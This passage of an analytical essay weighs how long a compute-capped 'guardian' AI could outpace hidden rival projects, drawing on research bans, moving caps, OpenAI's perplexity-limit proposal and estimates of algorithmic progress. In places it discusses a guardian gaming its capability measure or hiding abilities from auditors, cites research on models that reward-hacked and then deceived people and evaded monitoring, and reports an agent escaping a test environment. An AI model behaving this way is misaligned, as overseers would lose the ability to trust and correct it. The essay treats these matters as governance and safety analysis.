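MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. At that ratio, the limit falls to the level of most home computers after 3.5 to 4.6 years. A higher starting limit only delays this, because the limit keeps falling by a constant factor while home computers stay the same or improve.

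For a guardian that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the limit could start a thousand times higher, at 16,000 H100s. It would fall to the level of a home computer after 10 or 11 years if g were 3, and after about four years if g were 20. These estimates assume that R keeps falling at the same pace.

Enforcement would become difficult well before then. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. The MIRI post concedes that even the treaty's starting limit of 16 H100s probably isn't reliably enforceable. One commenter on the post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. The commenter argued that no government could practically enforce a limit that low, so a good plan should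 not depend on one.

Governments could control ordinary computers without inspecting every home. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes what Plan A's designers suggest if production of consumer hardware looks likely to double. Governments could cap the total and let companies trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. The same measures could also be used if training AI came to require less computing power, though they would do less about the computers people already own.

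A falling ceiling also works only if the authorities know how far R has fallen. If someone discovers a method with a gain of 7.2, the ceiling has to drop immediately to about a seventh of what it was, and clusters that were legal the day before become illegal. If the discoverer keeps the method secret, the ceiling stays too high until others find out. This is one reason the MIRI treaty combines a research ban with adjustable limits. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days without further approval. The body would also test models from monitored runs to detect any progress made despite the ban.

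### Would a guardian's mandate cover research?

The AI Nanny's mandate to block threatening technologies seems to cover more efficient training methods, since each one brings a rival AI closer. Goertzel also had selective bans in mind. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", in which people give up particular dangerous technologies and keep the rest. Goertzel doubted anyone could enforce this without some form of AI Nanny.

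Even so, the mandate does not automatically require a research ban. A training method is harmless until someone uses it to train a powerful system, so the guardian could permit the research and stop any training run large enough to produce a rival. This would work as long as the guardian could detect every such run, but as R fell, those runs would become smaller and easier to hide.

The best reason for acting earlier is that a guardian can dismantle a data centre but can't make thousands of researchers forget a published method. Suppose it starts with a thousandfold lead, g is 3 and hidden projects have constant compute. If it waits three years and then stops all further progress, its lead will have fallen to about 37-fold and will stay there. An effective ban would therefore have to begin while the lead still looked comfortable and the need for a ban was hardest to see.

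Some of the Nanny's other goals count against a ban. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Whether they would oppose this ban might depend on how much they feared a rival AI and whether they expected to lose useful technology.

The Nanny would also have a mandate to end the practical scarcity of useful resources, and Goertzel's examples include computers. That mandate is hard to reconcile with Article VIII's limits on better AI chips, and harder still with a ceiling that falls until it covers home computers. A guardian trying to keep computers plentiful would therefore have a reason to restrict algorithms instead.

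A complete ban would conflict with the Nanny's mandate to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, because developing that successor would require research. Article VIII's controlled category could resolve this conflict by letting approved researchers continue under the guardian's supervision. Carl Shulman suggested something similar when he read Goertzel's rule as a ban on unauthorised advances only. But the researchers' discoveries would lower R for any hidden project that stole them, so the guardian would have to protect this research almost as closely as its own weights.

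### A guardian that interferes as little as possible

A guardian with a narrower task than Goertzel's Nanny could stop rival AI and otherwise leave people alone. A research ban at first seems incompatible with that task, because it restricts people who have built nothing dangerous and may never intend to. Acting only against projects close to producing a rival would seem to fit the task better.

In the long run, a research ban may interfere less than the alternative, if minimal interference means affecting as few people as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A guardian that left them alone might eventually have to monitor everyone who owns a computer. However, the ban places a heavy burden on those few researchers from the start.

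The guardian could also choose a milder form of suppression. *Why a research ban?* accepts that no law can stop scientists from thinking about efficient algorithms in private. The guardian could tolerate private work and prevent only publication, which would still deprive hidden projects of most of what others discover. Or it could restrict only research done by AI systems. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, and notes that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. The larger the AI systems' share of research, the more this narrower rule would reduce g. The rule would be harder to enforce against small models, which people can copy easily and run on their own machines.

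How long the ban would last matters as much as how many people it affects. One premise of Goertzel's argument for a Nanny is that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable. The MIRI treaty is meant to end when conditions are safe enough, for instance when researchers have a years-long record of solving AI safety problems. A guardian could adopt a similar condition. But if it held off superintelligence forever, as *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* allows, the ban would have to be permanent too, unless R stopped falling at a level beyond any hidden project's means.

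A guardian committed to minimal interference might therefore accept a narrow, temporary ban on algorithmic research, but only if it expected to lose the ability to detect small training runs. If it could detect a dangerous run on any computer without intruding on the owner's other activities, it could leave research alone. Otherwise, it would have to restrict research early, monitor ordinary computers later, or find a way to stay ahead of rivals it had failed to stop.

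## The case for leaving research free: more resources for the guardian, or a cap that moves

A guardian's operators can also use better algorithms. If its capability has to stay fixed, they can run more copies of it on the same chips. If the cap can move, they can make the guardian more capable. Both approaches are meant to keep the guardian stronger than anything researchers' discoveries make possible, without restricting their research. The published arguments are mostly about companies and their models, so they need some adjustment to apply to a guardian.

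### More copies on the same chips

A cap limits what one copy of the guardian can do, but it need not limit how many copies run at once or how fast they work. Running a trained model (inference) takes less computation as methods improve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how quickly this happens, using the lowest prices companies charged for running language models between April 2024 and late 2025 and the amount of text each model processed during a test. It found that the price of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For software engineering, there was too little data to be confident that the price fell at all.

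Cheaper chips and price competition explain part of the fall. To reduce the influence of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so providers can't charge much more than the computation costs them. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about a factor of 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

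Suppose a guardian's chips can run 10,000 copies at the start, and training and inference both become three times as efficient each year. As in the earlier example, a hidden project has a thousandth of the compute it needs and gets no new chips.

| Years after the start | Copies of the guardian on the same chips | Hidden project's compute, as a share of what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
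| 2 | 90,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 810,000 | 8.1% |
| 6.3 | about 10 million | 100% |

By the time the hidden project can match the guardian, the guardian's operators can run a thousand times as many copies as they started with, or fewer copies at higher speed.

The extra copies would be most useful for finding hidden projects. As the clusters worth looking for shrink to a third of their size each year, the same stock of chips could form three times as many. A guardian with three times as many copies could keep up with analysing the evidence, though it would still need access to that evidence.

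The threefold figure may be too high for a guardian. Much of the measured fall probably comes from newer models that reach an old score with less computation. To get the same benefit, the guardian's operators would have to keep replacing it with equally capable versions that need less computation, perhaps through distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one). They would also have to check each replacement for changes in behaviour. If they never retrained the guardian, it would gain only from better ways of running the same model.

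The fall in prices also varied with capability, from about 31-fold a year for models with the highest scores on the science test to 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. If small models improve slowly because they have little waste left to remove, the guardian's gains would slow as its replacements shrank. At 1.7-fold a year, its operators could run only about 28 times as many copies after 6.3 years.

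### Whether numbers make up for quality

The hidden project also benefits when inference takes less compute. In the last row of the table, a project with a thousandth of the guardian's chips can run 10,000 copies of its new model, as many as the guardian had at the start. The guardian still outnumbers it by a thousand to one, but that advantage comes entirely from having more chips, and better algorithms have not increased it.

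A small extension of the cap lifetime formula shows how much this advantage is worth. Suppose that outnumbering a rival n to one makes up for a deficit of nᵃ in effective training compute. If a is 0, numbers are useless. If a is 1, a thousand copies make up for a thousandfold deficit. Suppose also that the guardian has R/B times as many chips to run on as the hidden project, the same ratio as in training. The project then needs (R/B)ᵃ times the compute required for parity. Putting this in place of k gives, for a project with constant chips:

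T = (1 + a) × ln(R/B) / ln g

With a thousandfold lead and a g of 3, T is 6.3 years if a is 0, 9.4 years if a is 0.5, and 12.6 years if a is 1. Even if more copies were a perfect substitute for quality, they would only double the cap's lifetime. The formula ignores that a more capable rival would probably cost more to run per copy, which would favour the guardian.

At an a of 0.5, giving the guardian ten times as many chips to run on would add only about a year to its lead. Using those chips to train a more capable guardian would add 2.1 years but require raising the cap.

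The value of a is unknown and probably differs from task to task. Searching shipping records is easy to divide among many copies, but outwitting a more intelligent opponent may not be. In Goertzel's comparison with a room full of chimps, a guardian far behind its rival would be one of the chimps, and adding more chimps would not help much. This is less of a concern when the rival is only slightly past parity, so extra copies are most useful if the guardian finds the rival early.

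Pilz and colleagues write that where commercial AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or law, a small advantage in performance may bring disproportionate rewards. A guardian that fell slightly behind could therefore suffer disproportionate losses. But they also write that companies that lead early may build up advantages unrelated to performance, such as economies of scale, and keep them after others have caught up. A guardian's equivalent would be its hold over chips, robots and surveillance.

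The argument from copies also has a problem that better evidence about a would not solve. If many copies together can defeat a more capable rival, they can also do things no single copy could. At an a of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in copies is equivalent to about a 32-fold increase in training compute. Designers who would not accept a guardian trained with 32 times the compute have little reason to accept the larger group. They could limit the total number of copies and their speed, but then cheaper inference would do little except reduce the cost of running the guardian.

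However, running more copies and raising the cap carry different risks. Designers can study one copy closely before they run a million, and they can have the copies check one another. A larger model might have abilities that nobody has seen. Someone who mainly fears what a single mind might plan could reasonably prefer more copies to a higher cap.

### Defences built during the lead

A guardian may not need a permanent lead if it can use a temporary one to make the world safer. Leading companies usually encounter a dangerous capability before smaller actors can afford to develop it. Pilz and colleagues argue that the leaders can use that time to test how dangerous the capability is, share what they learn with governments and build defences with their models. For example, an advanced model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

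For a capped guardian, that period is the cap lifetime. A weakness it finds and repairs in year two stays repaired in year seven, even if a hidden project has caught up by then. The guardian could use its lead to secure the equipment that tracks chips and computer networks, including those that hold its own weights. T would then need to be only as long as this work takes.

Unlike those companies, a capped guardian does not keep improving, so a more capable rival might eventually find weaknesses that the guardian missed. Defences that do not depend on out-thinking the attacker, such as physical control of chips and power supplies, would last longest.

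In fields that heavily favour the attacker, as biotechnology may, even a much better model might provide no defence. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch early for dangerous AI capabilities in such fields and prepare ways of restricting their spread. They give the same advice about AI systems that turn out to be inherently uncontrollable, which a guardian exists to prevent. In these cases the guardian has to stop a project before it succeeds. Extra copies of the guardian would help detect the project, but might do little to repair the damage if the guardian failed to stop it.

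### A cap that follows the state of the art

If no fixed level can last, designers could raise the cap as hidden projects catch up. Let m be the factor by which the guardian's effective training compute grows each year. The lead then shrinks by a factor of g × h / m a year, and the cap lifetime becomes:

T = ln(R/B) / ln(g × h / m)

With a fixed cap, m is 1. If m equals g × h, the lead never shrinks. The table uses a thousandfold lead, a g of 3 and a hidden project with constant chips.

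| Yearly growth of the cap (m) | Years until a hidden project catches up | Guardian's effective compute by then, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 10.0 | 57 |
| 2 | 17.0 | about 130,000 |
| 2.5 | 37.9 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | never | no limit |

Raising the cap slowly therefore extends the guardian's lead by a useful amount. If the cap grows by half each year, the lead lasts almost four years longer, and the guardian ends up with 57 times its original effective compute. For the lead to last 38 years, however, the guardian would have to become so powerful that its designers could learn almost nothing about it from its original level.

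As with a cap on compute, the guardian could retrain with published methods to grow by up to a factor of g a year, and it would need more hardware only to match improvements in hidden projects' chips.

The operators could raise the cap in steps rather than continuously. If they started with a thousandfold lead, they could wait until it fell to a hundredfold and then raise the cap tenfold. At a g of 3, they would have about two years between steps to test the next version. They would need to track the lead, which is easier when researchers publish their methods than when a ban drives the work into secrecy.

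The computer scientist Boaz Barak has described something similar for a world with many AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that Barak suggests people use monitoring and control to keep well-behaved AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that the well-behaved AIs can keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the world is not on course to achieve this. According to Mowshowitz, the plan would also require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. The operators of a single guardian would face the same problem, because they would have to choose m.

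### OpenAI's evolving limits

Altman and Brockman's proposal for company models is the most prominent recent case for a limit that moves. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, they say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that people must limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Their main reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

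The limits could loosen if methods for making AI safe improved or if people became more capable themselves. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants all the leading companies to adopt the limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment, and that the pause set it back against competitors.

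The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, calls it a fancy way of saying there should be no limits at all. That is too harsh if the safeguards are binding, since a company that could not meet them would have to stop, but it is fair if companies decide for themselves when they have met them.

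OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. The model assigns a probability p to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, based on the tokens before it. Its loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

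Pachocki (2026) argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before Altman and Brockman's post. In his view, most modern AI methods use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large amount of data. Tracking that process would then show how fast the underlying intelligence is growing. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

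### Kaplan's reply and the problems with perplexity

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's scores, offered to collaborate on shared measures and agreed that people must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning if a limit were based on it.

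Anthropic's figures for several OpenAI models strongly support the first of these objections. The Chinese columnist 极客慢生活 (2026) reports them in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

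Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph, which covers a longer period, shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A guardian capped at GPT-4's perplexity could have become as capable as GPT-5.2 without breaking the rule.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough speed for this drift. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests, from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the rise at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75.

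Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed them to focus on other kinds of training. If it does apply, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. For a guardian, a fixed perplexity limit would then be a cap on capability that moves at a speed nobody has chosen.

The measure is simple to game in principle. A model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text containing it, because −ln p grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the model could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and expect that companies could find subtler versions. They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data, and give a model some extra training to bring out any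 ability its developer has hidden.

A company might game the measure to sell a better product. A guardian's operators would have less reason to, but a guardian that aimed to become more capable might game it without telling them. Auditors would then be looking for tricks devised by a system at least as clever as they are.

The pressure towards reinforcement learning matters for a guardian too, because it can make a model behave badly. The model learns to do whatever earns a high score, including exploiting mistakes in the scoring. 极客慢生活 cites research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. The column adds that Kaplan wants any limit to account for a model's capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitors. A guardian's cap would need both measurements, since its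 operators depend on its honesty as well as its capability.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support a perplexity limit for companies, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would slow progress somewhat and set a standard that people could improve later. That is sensible as a first step between companies, but a guardian's designers would need a better measure, because a mistake could leave them with a guardian already too capable to correct.

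### Keeping up with rivals and staying within human control

OpenAI's limits would rise as people became better at understanding and controlling AI, whereas a guardian's moving cap would have to rise as hidden projects became more dangerous. Nothing ensures that understanding and control would improve as fast as the danger grew.

Suppose progress in safety allows the guardian's effective compute to double each year, but the guardian needs it to triple to keep its lead. The operators could follow the safety limit, which gives them the 17 years in the table. Or they could triple the guardian's compute anyway and rely on a system they no longer know how to supervise. Tripling would become more tempting as the lead shrank, and the guardian might recommend it.

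A limit that applied equally to everyone would not protect a guardian either. Companies that all stop at the same threshold are roughly equal, which suits OpenAI's aim of keeping cautious companies from falling behind, but a guardian needs to be well above everyone else. Its designers would need one limit for the guardian and a lower one for other developers, and would have to persuade those developers to accept the difference.

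The greatest drawback of a moving cap is that it weakens the reason for having a cap. A fixed level lets people test one system thoroughly and learn from years of experience with it. Each rise replaces that system with one that has a shorter record. Suppose, for illustration, that each new version has a 2 per cent chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss. If the operators raised the cap tenfold every 2.1 years, they would raise it nine times in 20 years and face about a 17 per cent chance of at least one such flaw. Over Goertzel's 200 years they would raise it 95 times, and the chance would be about 85 per cent.

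The risk of raising the cap might fall as people learned more about safety, or it might grow with each increase. Pilz and colleagues write that performance rises smoothly with better training, but that the practical capabilities it brings may emerge abruptly and are hard to predict. A small rise in the cap could therefore produce a large change in what the guardian can do.

But a fixed cap also carries a risk that grows with time. At some point, a slightly more capable guardian becomes safer than an obsolete one. The case for a moving cap is strongest if its operators raise it as little and as late as they can, and only after safety research has caught up. If that research stalls, the cap has to stay fixed, and its lifetime is again limited.

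### A cap that expires

Designers could also accept that the lead will end and plan for it. Goertzel's Nanny had a time limit, though 200 years is far longer than a guardian with a fixed cap could keep its lead at current rates of progress. A guardian with a shorter mandate would protect people for a few years while they worked on making more powerful AI safe. It would then hand over to a successor or some other arrangement before any hidden project could match it.

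Setting the mandate's end date in advance would be risky because estimates of g differ widely. A better rule would end the mandate when the lead fell to a set size, such as tenfold, although that requires a good estimate of what hidden projects can do.

The period after expiry could be more dangerous than the period before the guardian existed. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a perplexity limit would still have reason to look for better algorithms, even if they could not use them fully. These discoveries could leak or be stolen. If the limit ended or a company broke it, that company could use them all at once and quickly approach the level it would have reached without a limit. With a g of 3, any developer who could afford the guardian's original training run would have a thousand times that run's effective compute after 6.3 years. If the operators of a moving cap waited a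 long time between rises, the accumulated unused methods would also make each rise larger.

The delay can still have value. Larsen and colleagues argue that unused progress does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained, and that people could avoid the sudden jump by lifting the limits gradually. A guardian could do this by allowing others to build slightly more powerful systems each year while its lead was still large enough for it to intervene.

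Larsen and colleagues would still prefer to stop unused methods from accumulating. They would support OpenAI's proposal much more strongly if it also limited research into better training algorithms, a restriction that a moving or expiring cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

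## How fast compute requirements have been falling

Published estimates of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, range from about 1.3 to 60. If a guardian starts with a thousandfold lead over a hidden project that gets no new chips, the lead lasts 26 years at the low estimate and less than two at the high one. The estimates differ partly because the data is thin and partly because they measure different things. Some cover only the first stage of training, some include gains from better data, and some measure progress at the frontier rather than how fast followers catch up.

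### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Hernandez and Brown measured it directly by matching an old result with newer methods.

Frontier progress is the improvement in the most capable systems that comes from better algorithms, for a given compute budget. It is harder to measure because nobody spends a frontier-scale budget on outdated methods. Measuring how much the methods of 2025 improved on those of 2019 at today's scale would require training a model with 2019 methods and a 2025 budget. Researchers instead test the old methods on small models and extrapolate, or infer the answer from statistics on released models.

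Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows the capability is possible and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it. It may also be able to train on the leader's outputs.

A capped guardian's designers should care mainly about catch-up progress, because a hidden project only has to repeat, with less compute, what they have already done. Frontier progress matters more if a rival must be much more capable than the guardian to defeat it, or if the guardian's operators want to know how capable it could become under a moving cap.

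### From AlexNet to language models

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, EfficientNet could do this with a 44th of the compute, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or a g of 1.7.

The pace measured by this method depends heavily on the target. According to *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Epoch AI's summary of its own work on image recognition, it can vary about tenfold with the test and score chosen. Progress looks faster when the target is harder, because early models could have reached an easy target with a little more compute but might have needed an enormous amount to reach a hard one. A guardian at the limit of what its developers could build would be a hard target, so an average over easier targets may understate how fast its lead shrinks.

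Epoch AI instead fitted a statistical model to about a hundred image-recognition systems and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 25 months.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same approach to more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. The study starts from an equation for a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

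L = E + A/(uN)ᵅ + B/(vD)ᵝ

N is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from data. The multipliers u and v represent better methods and grow exponentially with the publication date, so a 2023 model counts as if it had more parameters and text than it really had. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of u and v add up to the rate at which compute requirements fall.

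The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation. They concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months, a g of 2.8. The published interval is about 2 to 22 months, or a g between 64 and 1.5. An earlier preprint gave a narrower interval, which Epoch AI reported as 5 to 14 months. The published interval is wider because it uses updated data.

The study has limits that matter for a guardian. It covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and not later stages such as reinforcement learning. Its figure also combines gains from better algorithms with gains from better training data. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the figure implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers did not find even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that extremely small models can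 match much larger ones by using every modern method.

### Combining many tests

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models reach the top score, which makes long trends hard to measure. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that each model has one level of capability and each test one level of difficulty, and that a model scores 50 per cent on a test when the two are equal. They fitted the scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models, many of which had never taken the same tests.

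They then related capability to compute with a straight line:

capability = s × ln(training compute) + q

The slope s measures how much extra compute improves capability, and q measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δq/s) times less compute.

To estimate s, the researchers needed models of different sizes made with the same methods. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average s of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, q rose by 0.297 a year, so compute requirements fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

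A small error in s changes g a lot, because s divides the exponent. With the same rise in q, Llama 2's slope of 0.20 gives a g of 4.4, while Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 gives 12. When Ho and colleagues recalculated everything for each generation separately, they got a g of 5 for the original Llama (95 per cent interval 2 to 10), 4 for Llama 2 (1 to 10) and 20 for Llama 3.1 (7 to 50). They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

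The main estimate follows the most capable models, so it is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up progress. In an appendix, the researchers measured catch-up progress directly. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability and tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each band. The compute required fell by 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold.

They considered this method unreliable. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the training compute. The comparison shows that two companies differed in efficiency at about the same time. Treating it as a monthly trend would imply that compute requirements fall 244-million-fold in a year.

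### Scher's analysis and the objections to it

Aaron Scher thought measuring catch-up progress directly was the most intuitive approach, and made it the basis of the estimate that MIRI published in December 2025. He combined Epoch AI's training compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten tests. For each of several scores, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them.

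The median fall across Scher's lines was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to scores with more data was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. Scher's overall judgement, which also took earlier research into account, was a g of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The line for a score of 20 is close to a real example of a capped guardian's position. It starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and includes eight models through July 2025. The line falls 8.6-fold a year. At that rate, a guardian held at roughly GPT-4's level would have lost a thousandfold lead in 3.2 years.

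Other lines are much less believable. The line for a score of 45 covers only seven months and falls about 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted average drops from 57 to about 25.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made several objections in comments on Scher's post. He first argued that the result was due to two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make it easy for later models to match them with less.

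Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but thought the fall in the average was still a large change from removing two models.

Shah also proposed treating progress against wasteful models separately from progress against efficient ones, which would help a guardian's designers. If they trained the guardian wastefully, part of its apparent lead would not be real, because a hidden project could use better methods from the start. They should therefore base R on the best methods available rather than on the compute they used.

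Shah's second objection was that the method is unreliable because its estimates range from about 1-fold to many thousand-fold a year. Scher replied that the spread casts doubt on any exact figure, but that most of the estimates were still higher than the threefold rate Scher had previously believed. This is a fair defence of the claim that catch-up progress is fast, but not of the figure of 60 in the post's title.

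Shah added that developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and that test questions leak into training data. Both problems make newer models look more capable than they are. Scher agreed that they were important limitations. A hidden project would need real ability, so its compute requirements may fall more slowly than test scores suggest.

They disagreed more about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scher counts these models as algorithmic progress like any other. Shah pointed out that they move part of the cost from training to running, so training compute no longer covers the whole cost. Scher thinks running costs are usually small compared with what a dangerous actor can spend. That may be true of a single cyberattack, but a long contest with a guardian that runs many copies would be more expensive.

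Despite these objections, Shah thought that 3 was too low for catch-up progress, and his own forecast turned out to be close to Scher's.

### A forecast that nobody can settle

Both forecasts started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and Shah each predicted the lowest training compute of any model to score 65 by 29 September 2026.

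| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80 per cent interval (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

Nobody can check either forecast as written, because Artificial Analysis repeatedly changed the index. Version 4.0 kept only seven of the ten tests, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It also made high scores harder to reach. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new scale, compared with 73 on the old one.

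Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the tests and their weights again on 16 June and announced another version on 4 September, 25 days before the forecasts fell due. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 5.0.1, which uses an almost entirely new set of tests.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash scored 41 in March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), but 32 on version 4.1.1 of the scale. A score of 65 in late 2026 is therefore much harder to reach than the one Scher and Shah had in mind.

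Comparisons within a single version of the index show that small models caught up with larger ones. On version 4.1.1, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* gives both models a score of 32, although Qwen uses 3 billion parameters at a time and MiMo uses 15 billion. If both had trained on the same amount of text, Qwen would have needed about a fifth of the compute. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, was one point behind a model with 753 billion.

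But a small model can still take a lot of compute to train if its developers use enough text. By the 6 × N × D rule, the 3 × 10²³ FLOP in Shah's central forecast would train a 27-billion-parameter model on only about 1.9 trillion tokens, and developers often use many times that. Settling the forecasts would require running the ten old tests on 2026 models whose training compute is known.

### Byrnes's sceptical breakdown

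The fast estimates measure progress as a single quantity. Byrnes (2026) examines its components in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concludes that the core learning methods have improved much more slowly than those estimates suggest.

Steven Byrnes accepts that the transformer was a huge advance, and he also counts as a gain the 2022 correction of a widespread mistake about how large a model should be for the amount of text it trains on. He thinks other improvements to core methods have cut compute requirements less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes up to a threefold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the model works on each token, and less than 1.5-fold to five other known techniques combined. He allows another factor of 2 for techniques missing from the study he relies on, by Gundlach and colleagues, for a combined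 factor of at most 9.

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories:

- **Longer inputs.** New designs let models handle much longer texts. Byrnes thinks this is very important but does not know how to express it as a saving in compute.
- **Better use of hardware.** Engineers make the same operations run faster on a given chip. These gains have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100 per cent of its capacity.
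- **Better data.** Developers pay experts to write training material, filter out poor text and use stronger models to generate examples for weaker ones.
- **New kinds of training.** Reinforcement learning and similar methods give models abilities that earlier ones lacked, so there may be no older model to compare them with.

The hardware category affects a guardian's lead by raising B, because faster software lets a hidden project perform more operations on the same chips. It does not reduce R, the number of operations needed to match the guardian.

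On this view, the 8-month halving time in *Algorithmic progress in language models* is largely an artefact of the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the size of this effect by estimating that efficiency doubles about every 7 months if compute grows as it did historically, but about every 13 months if compute stays constant.

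Byrnes also doubts a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is now about fourfold a year, which would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. He suspects double counting. For example, if a company runs its chips at 60 per cent of capacity and then buys many more, communication between them might cut that share to 40 per cent. If its engineers then raised it back to 60 per cent, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain as well as the full increase in chips. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

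#### GPT-2 and nanochat

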